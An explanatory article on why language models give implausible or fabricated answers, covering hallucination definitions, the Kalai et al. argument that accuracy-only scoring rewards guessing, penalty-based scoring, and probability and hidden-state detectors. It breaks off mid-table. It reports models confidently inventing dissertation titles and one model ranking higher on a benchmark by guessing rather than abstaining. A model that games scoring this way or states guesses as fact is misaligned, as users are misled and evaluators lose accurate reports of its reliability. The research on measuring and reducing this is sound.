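# Implausible and Unrealistic Answers from Language Models: What They Are and How They Are Detected

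## What makes an answer implausible?

Language models power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They learn statistical patterns from very large collections of text and use them to write answers, one small piece of text at a time. Some answers describe events that could not happen, propose plans that nobody could follow, or cite books and articles that do not exist, usually as confidently as the rest. Researchers have built many automatic methods for detecting such answers. Answers go wrong in quite different ways, and the type of problem determines which methods can detect it.

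Suppose someone without an oven asks a model how to bake a cake, and the model recommends forty minutes in the freezer. Someone else is free from one to five in the afternoon and asks for a museum plan. The model proposes three museums at ninety minutes each, which takes four and a half hours, not counting any walking. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a real example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked three chatbots for the title of first author Adam Kalai's dissertation. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", completed in 2002. DeepSeek gave a different title, at Harvard in 2005, and Llama gave a third, at MIT in 2007. All three titles and years were wrong.

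The freezer cake is *implausible* because ordinary or expert knowledge of the world makes it unlikely or impossible. An answer is *plausible* when that knowledge makes it likely enough that a reader would not reject it on sight. The museum plan is *infeasible*, because it breaks at least one constraint that the task or the world imposes, so nobody can carry it out. The dissertations are *fabrications*, content that the model made up and presented as fact or as a record.

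The labels overlap. The museum plan reads well until someone adds up the hours, so it is both plausible and infeasible. The invented dissertations are also plausible, since a computer scientist could easily have written any of them. Much of the literature would call them "hallucinations", though researchers dispute the definition of that term.

### From the probable to the inconceivable

Research on implausible events mostly uses four categories. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines them as follows, with ways of chilling a drink as examples.

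| Category | Meaning | Chilling a drink using... |
|---|---|---|
| Probable | Possible and commonplace | ice |
| Improbable | Possible but not commonplace | snow |
| Impossible | Breaks a law of nature, but might hold in a world with other laws | fire |
| Inconceivable | Makes no sense in any world, because of a conceptual error | yesterday |

The word "implausible" does not match any single row of the table. The fire and yesterday examples are both implausible. The snow example hardly is, because few readers would question it, though they would question many other improbable events.

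The drink comes from *Shades of Zero* (2025) by Hu, Sosa and Ullman, who wrote 70 such items and asked 149 people to sort them, using "nonsense" in place of "inconceivable". People agreed with the researchers' label on 96% of the probable items and 83% of the inconceivable ones, but on only 55% of the improbable and 63% of the impossible ones. Most of the disagreement was between adjacent categories. Participants called 36% of the improbable items probable, which is less surprising given that those items included baking a cake in an air fryer. They also called 24% of the impossible items nonsense.

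Another 50 people rated how likely each event was, from 0 to 100. Impossible events averaged 5.0 and inconceivable ones 4.2, a difference that was not statistically significant. So people can tell impossible events from inconceivable ones, but not by how likely they think each one is. Hu and colleagues leave open whether the difference is of degree or kind.

Researchers disagree on the boundary between impossible and inconceivable events. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) gives "the car was given a parking ticket by the brake" as an example of an impossible sentence. A brake is not the kind of thing that can issue a ticket, and Lepori and colleagues label sentences from the same source "inconceivable" for that reason. A result about "impossible" events in one paper may therefore concern what another calls inconceivable.

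Plausibility also comes in degrees within a category. *STRIVE* (Baghel, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2026) defines it as how well a whole described situation fits knowledge of events and the ordinary world. In its example, someone catches a football with their hands on the pitch. This is clearly plausible for a goalkeeper, somewhat plausible for a referee, somewhat implausible for a hockey player and clearly implausible for a ballerina. When eight people rated 120 sentences of this type, they disagreed most about those near the middle. Any yes-or-no label of "implausible" therefore requires a cutoff, and much of the apparent error near it is disagreement among the people who supply the labels.

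### Plausible and true are different things

Whether an answer fits what people know is one question, and whether it is correct is another. All four combinations occur.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Plausible** | Adam Kalai finished his dissertation in 2001. | Adam Kalai finished his dissertation in 2002. |
| **Implausible** | In January 2026 the United States captured the president of Venezuela. | A cake will bake in a freezer. |

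*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) treats incorrectness and plausibility as the two central dimensions of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues exclude implausible strings from their theory by starting from a set of plausible ones. They divide these into valid strings and errors, and call the plausible falsehoods among the errors hallucinations.

The two cells that matter most for detecting bad answers are the plausible falsehood and the surprising truth. A *detector* is a procedure that scores each answer and flags it if the score passes a *threshold*. A *false alarm* is a sound answer that gets flagged. Suppose three bad answers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three good ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. A threshold of 0.5 catches two of the bad answers but causes one false alarm. Raising it to 0.8 removes the false alarm but catches only one bad answer.

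Researchers use the AUROC ("area under the receiver operating characteristic curve") to compare detectors without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen bad answer scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the example, the bad answer scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.78.

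A detector's AUROC can vary greatly with the kind of bad answer it is tested on. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) tested several scores computed from a model's internals. Attention Score reached an AUROC of 0.96 on answers that were irrelevant to the question. On false answers in the third of three grades of severity, it reached 0.75 for history and 0.65 for counting. On incoherent answers it fell far below 0.5, because it gave gibberish a lower score than sound text. All the scores did better on false answers as severity rose. Severity is not quite the same as implausibility, but this is the pattern we would expect if detectors respond largely to how far an answer strays from a normal one.

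Plausible falsehoods are hard to detect because a detector that looks for oddities won't find any in them. A wrong year for Kalai's dissertation has the same form as the right one, and general knowledge doesn't rule it out. Birthdays are even harder, since each person has one correct date and, as Kalai and colleagues note, 364 incorrect ones, all of which look equally plausible.

It is also the usual case, at least for short factual questions. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) collected 13,960 hallucinated answers from four models about 15 kinds of fact, such as a person's occupation or university, and had another language model judge them with the help of web search. The judge rated 11,298 of them, or 80.9%, as plausible. The test was lenient, because an answer only had to be a credible example of the kind of thing asked for. "Fashion designer" passed as an occupation,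 while a vice-presidency at the publisher Condé Nast failed as a position in sport. The figure therefore shows that models seldom give the wrong type of thing, but someone who knew the person might have rejected more of the answers.

Language models used as fact-checkers have this problem too. *CANDY*, a benchmark for fact-checking Chinese misinformation, found that the models' explanations often presented plausible-sounding misinformation as fact (*CANDY*, 2025).

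The opposite mistake is to reject something true because it is surprising. In *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content* (2026), a language model that judged news videos by their content labelled a genuine construction accident as fake because the injury, an impalement on a steel reinforcing bar, was "highly improbable". On another set of videos, the model treated 29 February 2024 as a nonexistent date, which contributed to another false alarm. News is difficult for this kind of detector, since editors choose events partly because they are unusual.

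### Plausible to whom, and in what setting

The Venezuelan example in the table also shows how much plausibility depends on the reader. Within hours of the raid, *Wired* magazine asked several chatbots about it, and ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen." Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism recounts the episode in the *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR) article *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). That version of ChatGPT had training data only up to September 2024, when the capture would have been hard to believe. ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly when the Tow Center asked it the same question on 5 January, two days after the attack.

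The Tow Center therefore blamed the system's erratic decisions about when to search, not old data as such. Either way, the claim was the same both times, but the system drew on different knowledge. A milder case arose in November 2025, when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release. According to Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025), the model rejected the statement that the year was 2025.

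*PRobELM*, a benchmark by Yuan, Chamoun and colleagues (2024), defines plausibility relative to a date. Its running example is Marcelo, a Brazilian footballer who had played for a Spanish club since 2007. Spanish law let citizens of Latin American countries such as Brazil apply for citizenship after two years of residence. On 25 July 2011, "Marcelo is Spanish" was false but quite plausible. It became true the next day, when Spain granted him citizenship.

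To turn this into a test, Yuan and colleagues took facts that appeared in Wikidata, an open database, after a model's training data ended. The model had to rank each new fact above ten alternatives that were less likely given such database records, such as Chinese citizenship for a Brazilian. Among ten models of up to 7 billion parameters, which is small by present standards, the more factually accurate ones were not reliably better at this ranking. The method assumes that whatever happened next was the most plausible outcome, which is mostly reasonable, although databases also record unexpected events.

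Expert knowledge can make a claim seem more plausible or less. The research materials list chilling a drink using fire as impossible, but the gas refrigerators in many camper vans run on a flame. A specialist may immediately reject a drug dose that looks fine to everyone else.

Whether an answer is implausible depends on context as much as on knowledge. A dragon in a fairy tale is not a failure, because the standard for fiction is consistency with the story. *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?* (2026) tests whether models can detect "implausible knowledge" in fiction, meaning that a character states or acts on something the character is highly unlikely to know at that point. Such knowledge is not counted as implausible if the story has already established magic or a mind-reading device that explains it.

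Some statements are implausible even in fiction. Hu and colleagues point out that a reader can imagine a world in which someone levitates a feather with the mind, but not one in which someone levitates it with the number five. They concede that a determined reader could make sense of even that sentence, for instance by supposing that "the number five" refers to a particular hair dryer in a set.

### The probability of a claim and the probability of its wording

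A language model computes probabilities all the time, so it seems natural to use them as a measure of plausibility. They are, however, probabilities of text. The model divides text into *tokens*, and for most models, as Pimentel and Meister (2024) explain in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, these are pieces of words and not whole words. At each position the model gives every token in its vocabulary a *token probability*, the probability that this token comes next. The probability of a whole string $w$ is the product of these values, each conditional on the tokens before it:

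$$p(w) = \prod_t p(w_t \mid w_{<t})$$

The model writes an answer by drawing a token according to these probabilities, appending it and repeating, which is called *sampling*. A setting called *temperature* controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. Near zero, the model nearly always takes the top token, and higher values give unlikely tokens more of a chance. Baghel and colleagues generated their test sentences at 0.3 to get some variety without losing reliability. They also note that the built-in reasoning modes of some models fix the temperature. At each layer, the model represents each token as a long list of numbers, the *hidden state*, which some detectors use instead of the output probabilities.

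Reading $p(w)$ as the probability of a claim is a problem because one claim can be worded in many ways. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, give the example of "computer" and "PC". If both are right, they split the probability between them, and a wrong answer with only one usual name can get a higher probability than either. The obvious fix is to add up the probabilities of all strings that mean the same thing. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, accept this for simple cases but ask which event a string like "probably heads" should count towards. A long answer that makes several claims raises the same difficulty repeatedly.

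What people write is also a skewed record of what happens. Wagner and Abend report that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) found that many implausible sentences got too high a probability because they contained frequent words. Words related to the topic also raise a sentence's probability, which helps explain why the models that Michaelov and colleagues tested could rate a parking ticket from a brake as more likely than one from an explorer.

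People draw the same distinction when they judge text. In *The workweek is the best time to start a family* (2020), a study of claims written by the early language model GPT-2, annotators judged whether a person would plausibly *make* each claim. In one example from the instructions, the correct answer was yes even though the claim was probably false, because someone might well say it. A model trained on human text learns a lot about what people would say, including many popular misconceptions.

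Training a model to answer questions moves its token probabilities further from the probabilities of the events it describes. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. A model that aims for accuracy should predict "heads" on every toss, so the token probability of "heads" should approach 1 while the chance of heads stays at 0.6. Wagner and Abend argue that what other researchers call overconfidence is in part a confusion between these two quantities. They recommend that the model state its probability in the answer, as in "60% heads". This method targets the right quantity, but they admit that models' stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated, meaning that answers given a 60% probability do not turn out to be right about 60% of the time.

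## How are implausible answers related to hallucination?

Some definitions of hallucination include obviously absurd answers, such as the freezer cake, while others exclude them because they are absurd.

### Competing definitions

One definition of hallucination comes from research on summarisation, where a system's output has to be faithful to a source text. *Hallucination Detection* (2025) quotes it from two 2020 papers, one by Filippova and one by Maynez and colleagues: the output "appears non-sensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". A summary that adds something the article doesn't contain is unfaithful even if the addition is true. The word "non-sensical" means the definition also covers absurd output, but it doesn't specify how absurd an answer has to be.

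Chatbots often answer without any source text, so many researchers check the answer against facts about the world instead. According to *Leveraging NTPs for Efficient Hallucination Detection in VLMs* (2025), language researchers typically use "hallucination" for outputs that don't accurately reflect real-world facts. By that definition, the freezer cake answer is a hallucination. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, also includes information that is not "fully grounded or verifiable", which could cover a true statement that nobody can check.

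Kalai and colleagues count only plausible falsehoods as hallucinations, which excludes the freezer cake. The survey attributes a similar definition, "plausible yet non-factual content", to Huang and colleagues. *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* requires only that the output look fluent and coherent while being wrong, fabricated or illogical, so a fluent recipe for baking a cake in a freezer could count.

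A robot's plan is not simply true or false, so definitions of hallucination based on factual accuracy don't suit it very well. *Hallucination Detection in Foundation Models for Decision-Making* (Chakraborty, Ornik and Driggs-Campbell, 2024) therefore defines hallucination to cover decision-making systems as well. A hallucination is an output that either "conflicts with constraints or deviates from desired behavior in actual deployment" or is unrelated to the task, yet "could be deemed syntactically plausible under the circumstances". The developer chooses the constraints, which might be the facts in a database for a question-answering system, or the actions a robot can physically perform. In one of the paper's examples, some robot programs written by a language model told the robot to pick something up while it was already holding an object.

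Chakraborty and colleagues define plausibility as syntactic similarity to normal outputs, and they say it concerns phrasing, not content. The freezer cake is plausible in this sense because it reads like any other recipe. But they also describe plausibility informally as how believable an output is to a critic, and they expect a plausible plan to be "reasonable", which the freezer cake is not. Developers may also drop any of the characteristics they don't need. So the definition clearly covers infeasible answers, but it does not settle whether absurd ones count.

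| Definition | Freezer cake | Invented dissertation | Museum plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical, or unfaithful to a source | Yes, if absurd advice counts as nonsensical | Only if the model had a source to follow | Yes, if the visitor's stated hours count as a source |
| False about the world | Yes | Yes | Only if the plan implies that the visits fit |
| Plausible but false | No | Yes | Only if the plan implies that the visits fit |
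| Chakraborty and colleagues | Yes if "plausible" means well formed, no if it means believable | Yes | Yes |

Researchers who study *agents*, systems in which a model carries out a task through a series of actions, disagree about plans as well. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) formally defines a step as a hallucination if any part of it is inconsistent with the information or constraints it should respect, or with the agent's role. The definition has no plausibility condition, so absurd steps count, as do references to earlier results that never existed.

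*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) defines hallucination more narrowly, as an inaccurate model of the world that becomes visible to the user. Under this definition, an agent that describes its situation correctly but picks a poor plan has made a planning mistake rather than hallucinated. Chakraborty and colleagues could call the same plan a hallucination because it deviates from desired behaviour. The narrower definition is useful because it requires anyone who claims a hallucination to first specify the source of truth and how to resolve conflicts within it.

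Li, Yi and Chen (2025) think the usual focus on factual error is too narrow, because fluent and persuasive text can distort a subject in ways that conventional accuracy checks miss. They may well be right, but broadening the category makes it even harder to test for. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) recommends instead looking for specific, clearly defined kinds of hallucination, because it is hard to design a detector for something without a rigorous definition. Two detectors are also hard to compare if the researchers labelled their test answers by different definitions.

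### Why wrong answers tend to be plausible

A language model first learns to predict the text in a very large collection, a stage called *pretraining*. Spelling, grammar and the usual form of an answer recur throughout that text, but a particular person's birthday may appear once or not at all. The model can therefore learn that the answer to a birthday question is a date without learning which date, and it then produces a plausible guess.

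Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, turn this idea into a mathematical argument. They compare generating valid text with classifying text as valid or not, and show that generating it is in a sense at least as hard. In their classification problem, which they call Is-It-Valid, half of the test examples are valid strings drawn from the training distribution. The other half are errors picked uniformly at random. Any language model can act as the classifier. It accepts a string as valid if it gives that string a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors, and rejects it otherwise. The result is a lower bound on how often the model generates errors:

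$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the probability that the model generates an error, $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of test examples that it misclassifies, and $|V|$ is the number of valid strings. The term $\delta$ measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability of the strings above the threshold under the model and under the training distribution.

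The factor of two comes from the half-and-half test. Each error that the classifier accepts makes up only $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, but the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, so the model generates it at least twice as often as it appears in the test.

Now suppose the classifier rejects valid strings that make up 20% of the training distribution, and therefore 10% of the test. If $\delta$ is small, the model must also put roughly 20% of its own probability on strings below the threshold. Each of those strings has a probability of at most $1/|E|$, so the valid ones account for at most $|V|/|E|$ in total. The rest of the probability below the threshold must go to errors.

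For example, a question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses (the right date and "I don't know"), so the second term is about 0.005. If a model misclassifies 10% of the test examples and $\delta$ is 0.01, it must generate errors at least 18% of the time.

Kalai and colleagues assume in their proof that the training text contains no errors. This makes the result stronger, because real training data contains many mistakes and they expect it to lead to even higher error rates. The bound is weak unless $\delta$ is small. They argue that $\delta$ is usually small after pretraining, because a model with a large $\delta$ could improve its predictions just by scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but its $\delta$ is very large and it predicts text badly.

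The bound applies to a model's own probabilities used as a classifier, not to a separate detector that can look up the birthday in a register.

The theorem also does not prove that errors are plausible, since it starts from plausible strings. Kalai and colleagues note that the result still holds if they add nonsense and count it as an error. The theorem gives a lower bound, so it can show where errors must occur but not where they are rare. The comparison with classification offers an explanation for why errors are plausible. "Greatings" is easy to tell from valid text because spelling follows patterns, so a good model can learn to avoid it. Birthdays follow no such pattern, which makes a wrong one hard to tell from a right one. This account fits the observation that models rarely produce nonsense.

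Some errors are still implausible. Kalai and colleagues asked several chatbots how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, an eight-letter word with one D. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, and Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave answers as high as 6 and 7. The models are poorly suited to this task because they receive the word as tokens such as "D/EEP/SEE/K", not as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and answered correctly.

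### Facts that appear only once

For facts without any pattern, Kalai and colleagues derive a more specific bound. They assume that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of all the others. The *singleton rate*, $\text{sr}$, is the number of questions whose answer appears exactly once in the training data, divided by the number $N$ of training examples. With a probability of at least 99%,

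$$\text{err} \;\geq\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

Singletons, the facts that appear only once in the training data, matter because they indicate how much the model has never seen. The mathematician Alan Turing found that the share of a sample made up of one-off items estimates the probability that the next item will be new. If new birthdays keep appearing throughout training, more will appear afterwards, and the model can only guess or abstain on those, although it may well memorise the ones it saw once. Putting abstentions into the training data does not remove the bound.

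The bound can be well below 20% when there is little training data. With a million training examples, the third term is 0.12, which lowers a 20% bound to less than 8% even with perfect calibration. With a billion, the term is 0.005 and hardly matters. Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated model can get its error rate down to roughly the singleton rate, so the bound is fairly tight with enough data.

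The theory fits country capitals, which appear many times in training data and which models rarely get wrong, but it fits invented references less well. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a revised version published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out that publications tend to appear in many places, such as CVs, web pages and other papers' reference lists. Their singleton rate should therefore be low, yet models have been notorious for inventing them. The paper again attributes this to a poor model, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. That explanation is reasonable, but it means the singleton rate cannot predict one of the best-known kinds of fabrication.

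The same article reports that follow-up experiments by Miao and Kearns "largely" corroborate the relationship between hallucinations, the singleton rate and calibration.

Fabricated and false answers have other causes. Models copy misconceptions from their training text, and they make mistakes on unusual questions, such as whether a pound of feathers weighs less than a pound of lead. No amount of training text will let a model decrypt a securely encrypted message, so any specific answer to that request is likely to be made up. Chakraborty and colleagues add causes that arise while the model is writing. Each token depends on the ones before it, so one invented detail makes further invention more likely. A model may also ignore relevant material in the prompt and use outdated knowledge from training instead. Poor prompts also contribute, and *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language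 models* treats them as a source of hallucination separate from the model.

### How scoring rewards a guess

Developers could use *post-training*, the further training that turns a pretrained model into a useful assistant, to teach the model to abstain when it doesn't know the answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks discourage this because they give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under this scoring, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

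Their remedy is an old one from school exams, a penalty for wrong answers. The instructions set a threshold $t$ and tell the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. If the answer has a probability $c$ of being correct, its expected score is

$$c - (1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when $c$ is greater than $t$. Take a guess with a 50% chance of being right. At a threshold of 0.75 the penalty is 3 (the 2025 preprint misprints it as 2), so the guess is worth 0.5 − 0.5 × 3 = −1, and the model does better to abstain. Under ordinary right-or-wrong scoring the same guess is worth +0.5.

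| Threshold $t$ | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score of a 50% guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary scoring) | 0 | +0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −4 |

The rule works as intended only if the model can estimate how likely its answer is to be correct. An overconfident model will answer when it should abstain, and lose points.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Even there, an abstention might be judged unhelpful and get only 3 or 4 points, while a fair reply with some hallucinations gets 5 or 6.

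The *Nature* article argues against creating another hallucination benchmark, because developers would still care more about the established ones. It proposes adding stated penalties to those instead. It calls this an "open rubric", meaning that each question includes the rules for grading errors and abstentions.

### Tests and objections

The *Nature* article illustrates the incentive with two OpenAI models and SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini scored higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, 20.6% to 16.0%, but it answered 76.8% of the questions incorrectly, compared with 20.8% for GPT-5-mini. When both models were instructed to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini scored higher, 21.8% to 20.2%, so o4-mini had originally ranked first because it guessed more often.

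In a second experiment, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple way to reduce hallucinations on four models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. This reduced errors in all four models but also lowered their accuracy, so a developer aiming for higher accuracy would reject it. Gemini's accuracy, for example, fell from 0.71 to 0.61. With a stated penalty of 1 point per error, the same method raised every model's score. Gemini went from 0.46 to 0.55 and GPT-5 from 0.18 to 0.30.

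Most of that reversal comes from the penalty itself rather than from announcing it. When the graders applied the penalty without telling the models, the method still raised all four scores, Gemini's from 0.43 to 0.52. With the open rubric, the method also helped slightly when the stated penalty was zero, but for that case the researchers changed the method so that the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained. Announcing the penalty was evidently not enough to stop the models from guessing, since at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero without the method and would have done better by abstaining every time.

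These experiments show that the scoring rule changes which model or method looks best. None of them involved training a model under a different rule, so they don't show how much hallucination would fall if the benchmarks changed.

Benchmarks may also be only part of the incentive to guess. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the same argument about scoring but adds that the people who rate answers during post-training often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and the model learns from their ratings. Language models used as judges favor longer answers and often miss subtle errors. If developers keep relying on such ratings, penalties on benchmarks would not remove all the pressure to guess.

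Several writers have claimed that hallucinations are inevitable. Kalai and colleagues reply that this is true only of base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further. A program that answers from a calculator and a database, and otherwise says "I don't know", never hallucinates. This refutes the claim that hallucinations are strictly inevitable, though few people would want such a program as an assistant. Kalai and colleagues also cite theoretical work by Kalavasis and colleagues and by Kleinberg and Mullainathan. It shows that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid responses.

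Nor does web search remove the incentive, because right-or-wrong scoring still rewards a guess whenever the search finds nothing conclusive.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their framework is simplified. It counts a biography with one wrong date as an error, just like one that is wrong throughout. It also does not easily accommodate a hedged answer such as "sometime in autumn", which may be more useful than a wrong date or an abstention. The *Nature* article concedes that users rarely state a confidence threshold in their questions. A model could learn to abstain when the instructions state a penalty for wrong answers but still guess when someone just asks for a birthday.

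## Can a model's probabilities and internal states reveal an impossible claim?

The simplest detector uses the token probabilities that the model has already computed. It adds up their logarithms and flags a sentence when the total is too low:

$$\log p(w) = \sum_t \log p(w_t \mid w_{<t})$$

Taking logarithms turns a product of many small probabilities into a sum without changing which of two sentences ranks higher. A model trained on text about baking should give a lower total to a sentence about baking a cake in a freezer than to one about baking it in an oven.

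Longer sentences also get lower total log-probabilities, even when their claims are plausible. If every token has a probability of 0.5, the total is −6.9 for ten tokens and −13.9 for twenty, so a fixed threshold tends to flag long answers. Researchers often correct for this by dividing by the number of tokens, but an average can hide one improbable token. Suppose a hundred-token answer contains a wrong year with a probability of 0.01, and every other token has a probability of 0.9. Its average is −0.150. A sound answer whose tokens all have a probability of 0.85 averages −0.163 and therefore looks worse.

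Rare words also lower a sentence's total probability, even in a true report of an impalement on a building site, while frequent words and words related to the topic raise it. A low total does not show what is wrong with a sentence. In *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) compared the *surprisal* (the negative logarithm of the probability) of several kinds of odd sentence. Sentences with an odd meaning had higher surprisal than ungrammatical ones, and sentences that were merely strange things to say in the situation had about the same surprisal as ungrammatical ones.

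### When the impossible sentence is more probable

Michaelov and colleagues designed sentence pairs to test whether a model's probabilities track what is possible or only what is typical and on topic. One set begins "The cure for the disease was discovered by the" and ends with "doctor", "patient", "guest", "medication" or "stamp". The first three endings are possible, though only "doctor" is typical. The last two are impossible, but medication is related to disease and a stamp is not. The model gets a pair right if it gives the possible sentence a higher probability than the impossible one, so guessing would be right half the time. The sentences in a pair differ by only one word, so length hardly affects the comparison.

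The test covered base models with 135 million to 14 billion parameters. The paper reports 35 models, but its results list 40. Each English comparison had 154 pairs. The table shows the accuracy of three of the models and uses the disease sentences as examples.

| Possible ending | Impossible ending | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | BLOOM-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | stamp | 100% | 100% | 99% |
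| doctor | medication | 98% | 94% | 91% |
| patient | stamp | 97% | 97% | 96% |
| patient | medication | 79% | 73% | 78% |
| guest | stamp | 79% | 75% | 79% |
| guest | medication | 31% | 17% | 43% |

The choice between a parking ticket from "the explorer" and one from "the brake" is an example of the last row, where the possible word is off topic and the impossible one is on topic. Every model did worse than chance on these pairs in English, with Gemma-2-9B scoring lowest and BLOOM-1.7B highest. In Mandarin, the 25 models trained on that language scored between 22% and 50% on 57 pairs.

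Gemma-2-9B's 17% accuracy is far below the 50% expected from guessing. Much of this pattern seems to come from how closely each word is related to its context. In a regression on the English pairs, relatedness affected accuracy even after Michaelov and colleagues accounted for how typical the event was and how frequent the word was, both of which also mattered.

Michaelov and colleagues found that neither larger size nor more training fixed this in Pythia, a family of models that comes in ten sizes from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, with saved copies from different points in training. Before any training, when its weights were random, the largest model chose the possible sentence in 44% of the doctor–stamp pairs and 46% of the guest–medication pairs. After training, it chose correctly in 100% of the doctor–stamp pairs, the easier contrast, but in only 29% of the harder guest–medication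 pairs, which was worse than before training. All ten sizes finished between 25% and 38% on the guest–medication pairs.

The last row is a worst case because Michaelov and colleagues deliberately gave the impossible sentences more closely related words than the possible ones. It may still be relevant to chatbots, because absurd answers usually stay on topic. Freezers are closely associated with food, for example, which could raise the probability of the freezer cake. In another respect, the test is easier than real use. A detector normally gets one answer with no matching sentence to compare it with, so it needs a threshold that works across answers of different lengths and vocabularies.

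All the impossible sentences had the same flaw, an inanimate thing in a role that requires a living one. Such sentences can sometimes be read figuratively, or as the start of a longer sentence that makes sense. Michaelov and colleagues added a full stop to discourage readings of the sentences as unfinished. People who rated the English sentences found the impossible ones significantly less plausible. The results don't directly cover other impossible claims, such as a plan that needs more hours than the day has.

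### Directions in the hidden states

A model might represent the difference between possible and impossible events internally even if its output probabilities obscure it. Lepori and colleagues looked for that difference in the hidden states, starting with sentences from Hu and colleagues. Each sentence has matching versions in different categories, such as baking a cake in an air fryer (improbable) and in a freezer (impossible).

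The model reads each sentence separately, and the researchers record its hidden state at the final full stop, when it has read the whole sentence. They subtract one hidden state from the other and average the differences over all $n$ pairs:

$$\bar{v} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(r_i^{+} - r_i^{-}\right)$$

Here $r_i^{+}$ and $r_i^{-}$ are the hidden states of the two sentences in pair $i$. Whatever the sentences share, such as the cake, should largely cancel out. The average $\bar{v}$ is a direction representing the difference between the two categories. To classify a new pair, the researchers take the dot product of each sentence's hidden state with $\bar{v}$ and compare the results, which they call projections.

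Real hidden states contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If two training pairs give the differences (2, 1) and (4, −1), their average is (3, 0). New sentences with the hidden states (5, 2) and (1, 6) then score 15 and 3, so the method puts the first in the more plausible category.

Lepori and colleagues computed a separate direction for each of the six pairs of categories. They used eleven models, from the smallest GPT-2 to an OLMo-2 with 13 billion parameters, and chose the best layer by testing on pairs left out of the average. They also tried the directions on three other collections of sentences with different kinds of violation. One collection includes a sentence about someone who is about to be born with two wings, and another includes a sentence about a laptop buying a teacher. The third was the source of Michaelov and colleagues' English pairs.

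In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the directions classified new pairs at least as accurately as sentence probability for every pair of categories in the new collections, and sometimes much more accurately. The directions were reliable on pairs with an off-topic possible word and an on-topic impossible one, such as research funded by a traveller (possible) or by a microscope (impossible), while sentence probability was "systematically misled". Below 2 billion parameters the results were mixed, and probability was better than the directions at separating probable from inconceivable sentences.

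Success on the microscope pairs is not strong evidence by itself, because a much cruder method also did well on them. That method took the main directions in which the model's hidden states vary on ordinary Wikipedia text and picked whichever best separated Hu and colleagues' sentences. But it failed on pairs with the same words in a different order, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". Only the directions built from matched pairs worked on both kinds of pairs.

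The distinctions also emerged in a consistent order as models got larger, as training went on, and from early layers to later ones. The first was between inconceivable sentences and all the others, followed by probable versus impossible, probable versus improbable, and finally improbable versus impossible.

Lepori and colleagues classify a cure discovered by medication as inconceivable, not impossible. In their terms, the guest–medication contrast, which probability ranks in the wrong order, is therefore between the improbable and the inconceivable. That distinction is one of the first to appear in the hidden states. The distinction between a rare event and one that breaks a law of nature appears last, though it is often the one a reader needs when an answer looks strange.

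Projections can also give a score for a single sentence. Lepori and colleagues trained a small statistical model to predict, from three projections, what share of people would call an event possible. For comparison, they trained a second model on sentence probability. The table gives some of the examples they chose to illustrate the results for Gemma-2-9B.

| Someone is about to... | People who said "possible" | Predicted from projections | Predicted from sentence probability |
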